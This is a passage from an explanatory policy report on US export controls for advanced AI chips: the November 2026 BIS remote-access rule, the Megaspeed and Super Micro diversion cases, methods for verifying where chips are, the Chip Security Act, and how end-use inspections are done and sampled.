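The rule counts "linked data centers" together. Holland & Knight explains that these are separate sites whose network connections let them work as a single pool. A Chinese company does not necessarily avoid the threshold by using a middleman either, because the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for it.

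A separate test depends on the customer's share of a data center's computing power. If a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of that power, BIS holds that the chips were exported "for" that company and already needed a license under the October 2023 rule. This applies even to a data center far below 12 million TPP.

The obligations continue after delivery. If a data center later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its operator needs permission from BIS, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. "Commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users, are exempt if they do nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. It is hard to verify from outside that a system does nothing else, because the same chips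 can also train a language model.

Sellers must now also ask data centers how they check their customers and whether anyone in China or the other embargoed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If a center cannot or will not answer, the seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to both Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review instead treats a refusal as a red flag that the seller must resolve, which it might be able to do with evidence from elsewhere.

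Chips going to Malaysia and the other four countries now need a license whatever they are for. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, where the government and certain approved companies are exempt. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The monthly reports on sales to American-owned buyers must give the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. They need not include serial numbers, so they do not identify which chips a company received.

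### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to establish who controls a buyer. It bought large numbers of Nvidia chips when companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy them without a license, unless their headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. Whether the sales were legal therefore depended largely on who controlled Megaspeed.

Megaspeed's corporate records are public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), the company began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares went to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le. By November a company owned by James Tan, a Singaporean businessman, held the shares, and the records no longer listed Huang as a director. Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold in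 2024, to almost $3 billion.

Nvidia's compliance team checked Megaspeed and concluded that a company based outside China owned and operated it and that there were no Chinese shareholders, according to 自由財經's *黃仁勳旁謎樣女人 竟是晶片偷渡要角？*, a Taiwanese summary of a *New York Times* investigation. Nvidia also said that its staff had visited the sites several times and seen nothing wrong. The ownership finding matched the share register, but the register did not show who ran the company. Singapore's government later identified Alice Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson, and as one of its key controllers. The government suspected that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but found insufficient evidence of a crime.

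Megaspeed showed other warning signs. US officials who visited one of its data centers in Malaysia in September 2024 reportedly found Nvidia products still in their boxes. They suspected that some were bound for China but had no firm proof. Most of the chips had reportedly come through the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. In 2024 Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Such a lender can have a lot of influence over a company without owning shares, so a search for shareholders would miss that influence.

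No one has proven that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, or that it was under Chinese control in a way that made Nvidia's sales illegal. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has cooperated with BIS inspections. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. The case became widely known in November 2026 through reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US officials reportedly suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and the Justice Department has said it has not reached a conclusion.

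US authorities responded slowly. They opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not put Megaspeed, Apex and five others on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later.

Even then, McGuire argued that the listing would have no effect. He objects in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) that BIS did not apply the special foreign direct product rule it uses for some listed companies, so chips made abroad could still reach Megaspeed. His objection seems overstated for leading AI chips, which a separate worldwide rule already brings under US law. Shipping them to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, where the seven companies are, now also requires a license, so the gap he describes would mainly concern weaker chips.

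The November rule would have stopped Megaspeed from buying chips without a license, no matter who owned the company. BIS would still have had to find out who controlled it, but could have refused a license on suspicion alone. Under the old rules, the sale was lawful unless someone could show a reason to stop it.

### Cost and legal uncertainty

Companies object that this checking takes time and money. When BIS issued the 50% ownership rule, Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios (*How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*, 2025) that American firms could end up "chasing ownership records" while their license applications came back without action. A senior vice president at Exiger said that companies had known the rule was coming and that it gave them clarity. Both have an interest in the matter, since Monument represents technology firms and Exiger sells supply-chain screening.

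The American semiconductor industry's trade association had objected that the AI Diffusion Rule required licenses worldwide for mainstream products, regardless of their purpose or the size of the cluster (SIA, 2025). The November rule partly addresses this objection, because in most allied countries it requires a license only for data centers with large Chinese customers. For a data center near the threshold, checking also costs little compared with the hardware, which costs tens of millions of dollars.

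Small suppliers have a better case, because a company selling two servers cannot tell whether a data center is over the threshold without asking about all the center's customers, and the center may not want to share that list. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer import without a license. Standard disclosure forms, or a register of data centers that BIS has checked, would spare every supplier from repeating the same inquiry.

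The legal objections are harder to answer. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It now says that its October 2023 rule already covered chips used mainly by a Chinese company, and that companies that broke the rule should report themselves. National Law Review ridicules this as the discovery of a ban that nobody had noticed. A company that followed the earlier advice in good faith may now have to choose between reporting a violation and risking that BIS finds it.

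BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. Its legal authority is strongest over chips that have not yet shipped, since it has always been able to restrict exports according to their end use. Its authority is weaker when the chips are already in a foreign data center and only the customers change. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, and its regulations do define a change of end use that way. But WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill, so a company challenging the rule in court could use that history against BIS.

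## Keeping track of chips after delivery

Suppose BIS licenses the sale of 800 H200 chips to the Malaysian cloud company, on condition that they stay in a named building near Kuala Lumpur. Officials can visit that building but not every building that holds exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe four cheaper ways to check where chips are, which they think could be working within about a year.

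| Method | Who does it | Main cost | Access needed | When it is blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping papers | The exporter, an outside auditor or BIS | Staff time | Company and carrier records | After a foreign resale, or if someone forges the papers |
| Chip registry | BIS, using reports from sellers and owners | Regular reporting by every owner | Owners' inventory records | When an owner lies or hides a sale |
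| Random return requests | BIS or an auditor picks the chips, and the owner ships them | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | A few chips at a time | Between requests |
| Timing a reply | The chipmaker runs the servers, and the owner starts the check | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | A network connection to the chip | During shipping and storage |

None of the four shows who is using a chip over the internet.

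### Shipping papers

The reviewer takes a random sample of exported chips and collects the documents for each. The license, purchase order, invoice, end-use statement and US export filing should agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The reviewer then checks that the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data and freight documents to confirm the route and the receiving warehouse's records to confirm what arrived. If 100 servers left for Malaysia and the warehouse logged 60, the other 40 must be accounted for.

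An exporter's own compliance staff can do this work. BIS also has the authority to do it, although Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so. They suggest that outside auditors could do some of it, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. Language models could do much of the reading.

Shipping papers can look suspicious even without a mismatch. C4ADS found high-value chip shipments with round-number import values and no recorded weight, insurance or freight cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. One Hong Kong company in the data traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before US controls tightened.

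A competent smuggler will produce more convincing documents than that. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with documents for Malaysia and Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low and see it mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

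### A chip registry

A chip registry would list the serial number, owner and location of each controlled chip. The manufacturer already knows the serial numbers. BIS would need sellers to report who bought each chip, and owners to report when they move, resell or scrap one.

Most chip owners do not have to keep inventory logs today, since the general US recordkeeping rules do not cover them. One precedent is BIS's Data Center Validated End User program, which requires data centers that BIS has vetted in advance to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Extending these requirements to every owner would be harder, because BIS would need help from foreign governments to cover chips that change hands abroad.

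A registry contains only what people report, so BIS cannot use it alone to detect a consistent lie, but it makes lying harder because BIS can compare reports. For example, two companies might claim the same serial number, or a company might register 5,000 H100s in a building with one megawatt of power, which is enough for about 800. BIS cannot easily notice either problem while separate sellers hold the records. The other methods also depend on a registry, because BIS has to know which chips to ask for and who should answer.

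### Random return requests

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random from the registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the matching chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but it is not conclusive because a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records show where it collected the package. Even then, the request shows only that the chip was in Malaysia, which is not enough to verify a license condition that names a specific building.

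Data centers already remove chips regularly. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of hardware and memory failures. A few return requests would add little to this work, and BIS could lend out spare chips while the originals are away. Returns may be harder with Nvidia's newest rack systems, where several chips share a board and would have to travel together.

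For this extra work, the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica, or a cheaper chip with another chip's serial number on it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They rate the method as highly effective, but nobody has used it to enforce export controls. BIS could make cooperation a condition of new licenses, but it would have less leverage over the many chips that companies bought when no license was required.

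### Timing a chip's reply

The fourth method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. It needs "landmark" servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A check has three steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server verifies the signature and notes how long the reply took.

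Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In general:

maximum distance in km = 200 × reply time in milliseconds / 2

A landmark server in Singapore would be about 300 km from the chips near Kuala Lumpur. If the cable were perfectly straight and the chip answered instantly, the reply would take 3 milliseconds. Real cables bend, and the network equipment and the chip both need time, so it might take 7. A 7-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 700 km of Singapore, but that is enough to rule out China. The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest sizable part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply in under 19 milliseconds would be enough.

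To show that the chips are in Malaysia rather than Singapore or Indonesia, the server has to be closer. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 km, and all the land within that distance is in Malaysia. Servers also have to be close together near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the border, so a server there would need to get a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China.

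A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be congested. If the server in Singapore waits 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, which includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai. A regulator should therefore treat a slow reply as a failure to prove compliance and ask the owner for other evidence.

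The chip has to sign its reply because timing alone shows only that some computer near the server answered. An owner who had sent the chips to China could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to reply for them. Attestation ties the reply to a particular chip, because only that chip should hold the key. The number it signs has to be new each time so that nobody can replay an old answer. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by physical differences between them instead of by stored keys. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

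A determined owner with enough money and skill can still defeat the method.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, puts the median accuracy of location verification at about 60 miles (100 km). CSET's estimate is about 20 miles (30 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is usually precise enough to identify the country a chip is in, but neither is precise enough to reliably distinguish two neighboring data centers.

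Precision depends heavily on how close the measuring points are to the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 167 measuring points on the public internet located an older Nvidia chip, a V100, to within 270 km of its stated site. The same approach located a newer B200 to within 44 km because more of the measuring points were nearby. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 measuring points could give good accuracy worldwide.

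Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the firmware, the chip's built-in software, at under $1 million, and the cost of the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Their figures come from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by IAPS, a think tank that employs Grunewald and favors the method. Even a large error would not matter much. C4ADS traced 56 smuggled chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, $12.5 million for a year of servers equals the value of about 400 chips.

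CSET found timing more cost-effective than physical inspection. It recommends using timing, backed up by a small number of inspections.

**Limits.** The method misses diversion between the factory and the data center because a chip in a crate cannot respond. It also cannot reach chips in a data center that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. If there is a registry, missing responses can still be informative. At the Illinois replacement rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would expect to lose about 45 a year to ordinary failures. If 500 stop responding, BIS has a good reason to visit.

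Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald expect a full system to take about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years in their earlier survey of methods for checking treaties. A system for a treaty would probably take longer because it would have to withstand a hostile government.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional location software for its customers. It estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is free and became generally available in May 2026. Its main commercial purpose is to help data centers monitor the health of their chips.

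The customer installs a program on its servers. The program sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service but cannot change anything on the chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works with Nvidia's three latest generations, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on the newer two. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so the Malaysian company could use the software to report on its 800 chips, but the reports would lack the cryptographic proof that makes them hard to fake. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could fix this, since the H100 is also a Hopper chip.

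On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States, such as Megaspeed, to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies would use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

Voltgrid News points out that the announcement leaves out a start date, the chips it covers and what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the 3.4 million H200s and similar chips that companies asked to sell to China alone in about six months.

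### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act would make tracking, now a company's choice, a condition of export. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version in March 2026.

Under that version, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced AI chip that is exported or changes hands abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as existing techniques make this practicable. The department chooses the mechanism, and its options include timing a chip's reply, statements from companies, and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. Audits would suit data centers without an internet connection,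 but the department could also choose them for everyone, in which case the act could take effect without any tracking software.

Companies would also have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This wording suits the timing method, because a slow or missing reply counts as such a failure. Companies would have to report evidence of tampering too.

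*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) compares the deadlines with those in the original bill. The last column of the table applies if the act becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue the rule on reporting failures | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
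| Finish a study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |

After the study, the department would have two more years, until about December 2030, to decide whether to require stronger mechanisms. The original bill would have obliged it to require them. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, argues that these deadlines are too long given how fast AI is advancing. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which gives owners time to prepare. Her objection to an optional chip registry is stronger, because most ways of tracking chips depend on a record of where each exported chip is and who has it. The act would let the department keep such a record but would not require it to.

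### The three chip bills in Congress

The act is one of three chip bills that congressional negotiators have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill for 2027. The others are the AI OVERWATCH Act, on sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He gave it on 3 December 2026, according to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that he had not signaled support for the bills before.

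As of 5 December, none of the three is law. Both houses still have to pass the defense bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass too. But the White House can still press for changes, and it backed Nvidia in getting another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the previous year's bill.

Eastland's sources describe the changes to the three bills as minimal, so the Chip Security Act's deadlines have probably survived. Some details of the others did change:

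- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** The ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern would last at least 18 months, down from two years in the committee's version. The bill also has provisions against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, which could give BIS's November rule a firmer legal basis.
- **MATCH Act:** Companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft banned this work outright.

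In November 2026, the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang led both parties to seek stricter controls in the defense bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later. The scandal has little bearing on whether chip tracking works, but it made it much harder for Nvidia to oppose the bills.

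### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

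Foster's account matters less since 30 November, because a company that requires its customers to use location software cannot easily argue that such software is impossible. The association has a better case when it calls the technology "untested", because nobody has published results from a large deployment in which some owners were trying to cheat. Trade groups want the technology validated globally before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, calls this a catch-22, since only a global deployment could provide that evidence. A trial in two or three high-risk countries would be a sensible compromise, and the one-year deadline leaves some time for it.

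A chip's location does not show who is using it, as Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy points out in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025). But location is still worth knowing because smugglers also move chips physically, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

Hoefer also warns that tracking features would give attackers a new way into the chips and reveal where sensitive data centers are. The risk depends on the design. A timing check needs to send only a random number and a signature, whereas Fleet Intelligence also collects information about how the chips are running and sends it to Nvidia. A customer could reasonably accept a timing check but object to Fleet Intelligence. Security specialists told TRT World that location checks need not expose customers' data. The 2025 draft of the act would have prohibited features that weaken a chip's security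 or disable the chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

A promise in American law may not reassure foreign buyers. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Foster's plans may add to the suspicion. He intends to introduce a bill next year that would require the owner of an advanced chip to prove they have a license to operate it before the chip could connect. That would go much further than locating chips, because it would give the United States control over those already in use abroad.

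If buyers lose trust in American chips, some will choose Chinese ones, and the United States will lose both the sale and the ability to track the hardware. But tracking could help sales where BIS would otherwise hesitate to grant a license. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports the views of Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He complained that the November rule puts honest customers through another layer of checks, but he was happy to install Nvidia's software if it would help get their orders approved.

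## Inspecting a data center under an export license

An end-use check is a visit in which government officials confirm that an exported item is at the location, and with the user, that its license allows. Records and tracking software help BIS decide where to send people, but neither involves anyone seeing the hardware in person. The Malaysian order of 100 servers is again a useful example.

### The right to enter

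A BIS officer can inspect a private data center in Malaysia only if the Malaysian government permits the visit and the owner agrees to it. BIS can get the owner's agreement in advance by making access a license condition, and the server builder can also require access in its sales contract. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises cloud and data center companies to include audit rights, a duty to cooperate with end-use checks, and grounds for termination in their contracts. Many companies keep their servers in rented space, so the landlord should agree to inspections too.

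If the owner refuses anyway, BIS can revoke the license, deny later applications or put the company on the Entity List. These threats work well against a company that wants to keep buying American chips, but they may not sway one that already has all the chips it needs.

### Documents and notice

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company send its license, its end-use statement, its shipping and receiving logs, a map of the server racks, and an inventory with serial numbers before the visit. It should also send the names and credentials of the people who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors can then look for contradictions among the documents and with the site itself. In the Malaysian case, the receiving log should show 100 servers, the map should have room for them, and the building should have about a megawatt of spare power.

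Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects sellers to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, according to National Law Review. An inspector can compare those records with the center's current customer list.

The inventory list is often the hardest document to get, because most owners have no legal duty to keep one. The main exception was the Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS created in October 2024 to let vetted centers receive chips without a separate license for each sale. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the vetting could cover a center's customers and security, and that the host government had to give assurances about the technology's safety. The November 2026 rule abolished the program, as Holland & Knight note, so earlier papers that cite its inventory duties are out of date. BIS can still write those duties into individual licenses,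 which most sales to Malaysia and its neighbors now require.

Deciding how much notice to give is harder. Rehman worries that companies can move incriminating objects off-site before a predictable audit. With chips, the danger is mostly that the owner will use the notice to fill incriminating empty racks with borrowed or fake hardware.

Inspections abroad can rarely be a complete surprise, because the host government usually wants to know about the visit and someone has to let the inspectors in. But an inspector can announce the date and still choose which servers to examine after arriving. A day or two of notice also helps a cheater less if the servers have to be installed and running, because fitting out racks takes much longer than stacking boxes in a warehouse.

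BIS also has to choose which sites to visit. Concentrating on risky buyers finds more violations per visit but leaves companies that look respectable with little to fear, so it makes sense to reserve some visits for randomly chosen sites. If BIS visited a random 10% of sites each year, a given site would have about a 34% chance of at least one visit during a four-year license.

### At the site

The inspectors first check the people who receive them against the names and credentials sent in advance. They then count the servers and compare the total with the license and the receiving log. A count is quick and reveals any large discrepancy, but it can't distinguish a server from something that looks like one.

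Next, the inspectors should read the serial numbers of servers they pick at random from a list that covers the whole site. If staff choose, they will avoid any servers that are missing. Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining the labels for signs of tampering and testing whether the equipment works. Since serial numbers can be forged, they suggest using the numbers for screening and confirming the result with attestation from a powered-on chip.

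To confirm that the chips are present, the inspector connects a laptop to the chosen server and sends each chip a new random number to sign. Staff should first unplug the server from the outside network so that a chip in another country cannot answer instead. The inspector can also run a demanding program and watch the power meter, since a server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full speed, including its cooling, and an empty case draws none.

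A full test takes longer than reading a label and interrupts the customer's work, so inspectors would read many labels and fully test a smaller random selection.

### How many chips to check

If a site has declared 10,000 chips and 100 are missing, an inspector who checks 300 of the declared chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

The calculation is short. Each missing chip has a 300 in 10,000 chance, or 3%, of being in the sample, so it has a 97% chance of escaping notice. The chance that all 100 escape is roughly 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is just under 5%. In general:

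chance of finding no gap ≈ (1 − chips checked / chips declared)^(chips missing)

If only 10 chips were missing, the same sample of 300 would reveal a gap 26% of the time. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding one.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | about 300 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

If each check takes five minutes, checking 300 chips takes 25 hours and checking 2,600 takes more than 200 hours. The required sample size depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing. A site with 100,000 chips also needs a sample of about 300 if 1% are missing.

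The chance of detecting missing chips depends heavily on how the inspector spreads the sample. A smuggler is likely to take whole eight-chip servers, so the 100 missing chips would be 12 or 13 servers out of 1,250. An inspector who checks all eight chips in each of 40 servers has checked 320 chips, but has only about a 35% chance of picking a slot where a server is missing. Choosing chips from all over the building restores the 95% chance, but requires visiting about 270 servers.

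Looking for 10 missing chips at one site is probably not worth the effort, because ten H100s cost perhaps $300,000 and cannot train a leading model. Small losses would matter more if they happened at many sites. But if 100 sites of this size each lost 10 chips, checking a sample of 300 chips at each site would find some missing at about 26 sites, enough to reveal a pattern.

These calculations assume that the inventory list is accurate. If the owner has left the missing chips off the list, an inspector who samples from it will never look for them. The list should therefore come from BIS or the manufacturer, ideally through a chip registry, or at least add up to the number of chips delivered. Even an honest owner's list can contain errors. Ordinary replacements would leave about 45 wrong entries in a list that is a year out of date, and a sample of 300 would probably include one or two. An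 inspector who finds a single chip missing should therefore ask for the repair records before accusing anyone.

The arithmetic also assumes that the labels are accurate. If fakes with the right serial numbers have replaced the 100 missing chips, an inspector who only reads labels will find nothing wrong even after checking all 10,000. An inspector who recognizes a fake half the time has about a 78% chance of catching at least one in a sample of 300. When most of the hardware is fake, testing a handful of servers thoroughly is more useful than reading thousands of serial numbers.

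### The Super Micro case

US prosecutors allege that this kind of substitution happened at two inspections. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro, audited the company's inventory in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the real servers had gone to China by then, and that the auditors instead saw non-working replicas, of which the defendants had arranged thousands.

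Prosecutors allege that some of the same replicas were later set up in a rented warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the preparations took place in December 2025 and that one defendant allegedly made false statements to the visiting officer. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection, so it may have failed.

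Confirming that the hardware runs addresses this weakness. A replica with the right shape and a plausible serial number still cannot run a program or sign a random number. Because there were so many replicas, testing a few randomly chosen servers would very likely have exposed them.

Servers that are supposedly in storage are hard to test on site, because an ordinary warehouse may not have the power and cooling to run them. An inspector could choose several boxes and accompany them to a working data center for testing. BIS could also set a deadline in the license for installing the hardware. AI chips lose value quickly, so a company that leaves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in boxes should be able to explain why.

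According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors might have caught this by checking the person's name against a list submitted in advance. Surveillance cameras also recorded people preparing the replicas, so inspectors should ask for footage from the days before a visit.

The case is still in court. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and left the company's board. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling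 Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Singapore is also investigating. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation, and the company disputes this.

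### After the visit

Inspectors should leave with evidence that someone else can check. Avellar and Grunewald recommend photographs of the equipment with the time and location embedded, plus screenshots of the matching inventory records. The inspection report would then list the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies, the owner's explanations and what BIS should do next. BIS would keep all of it in a database and consult it when the company applies to renew its license.

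Good records make the next visit more useful. An inspector who finds chips still in their boxes, as US officials reportedly did at Megaspeed, can write down the serial numbers, return three months later and ask to see the same chips running.

A discrepancy should lead to a deadline for explaining it, then to a second visit or an investigation if the explanation is poor. BIS can stop further shipments in the meantime. A failed check can also support a criminal case. In the case against the owners of ALX Solutions, a small California company, the complaint listed a failed end-use check in Singapore among the warning signs, according to Morrison Foerster.

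### BIS's staff and budget

BIS has few people to do this work. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that the agency had "only 11 export control officers" conducting end-use checks overseas, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. They are responsible for all dual-use goods, not just AI chips.

An officer who completed two simple checks a week could do about 100 a year, so 11 officers could do about 1,100. At a large data center, two officers would need most of a week to travel, check 300 chips at five minutes each, review documents and write the report. If BIS assigned all 11 officers to AI chips, they could inspect roughly 250 large sites a year but would have no time for other checks.

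BIS had about $191 million in funding in fiscal year 2025. Congress raised its budget by 23% for 2026, which implies about $235 million, and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor-related enforcement. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027. For comparison, prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that about $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

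David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told the hearing that more money would pay for more agents, analysts and officers abroad. Even if an officer abroad cost $1 million a year including travel and support, 50 more would use less than a quarter of the proposed increase. But the new officers would take time to recruit and train, and BIS has other needs, including replacing outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the $450 million would not fully close the gap, and recommend methods that private companies can carry out alongside BIS.

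### Officers, auditors and live video

BIS could inspect a data center without sending an officer. It could accredit private auditors to visit the site, and either officers or auditors could inspect by live video.

| | Cost | Reach | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS officers on site | High, and the government pays | Narrow: 11 officers abroad, and only where the host government agrees | High if they test the hardware |
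| Accredited auditors on site | High, but companies could pay | Potentially wide, though BIS has not accredited any | High if they are independent |
| Live video | Lower, with some equipment to install | Wide: any site with a connection and cooperative staff | Medium: staff can stage what the camera sees |

Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds of video inspection. In one, fixed cameras film the servers, and company staff join live sessions. In the other, a staff member carries a camera through the building and follows the inspector's instructions. Fixed cameras can monitor continuously, but installing them requires access to the site, while a walkthrough can take place almost anywhere.

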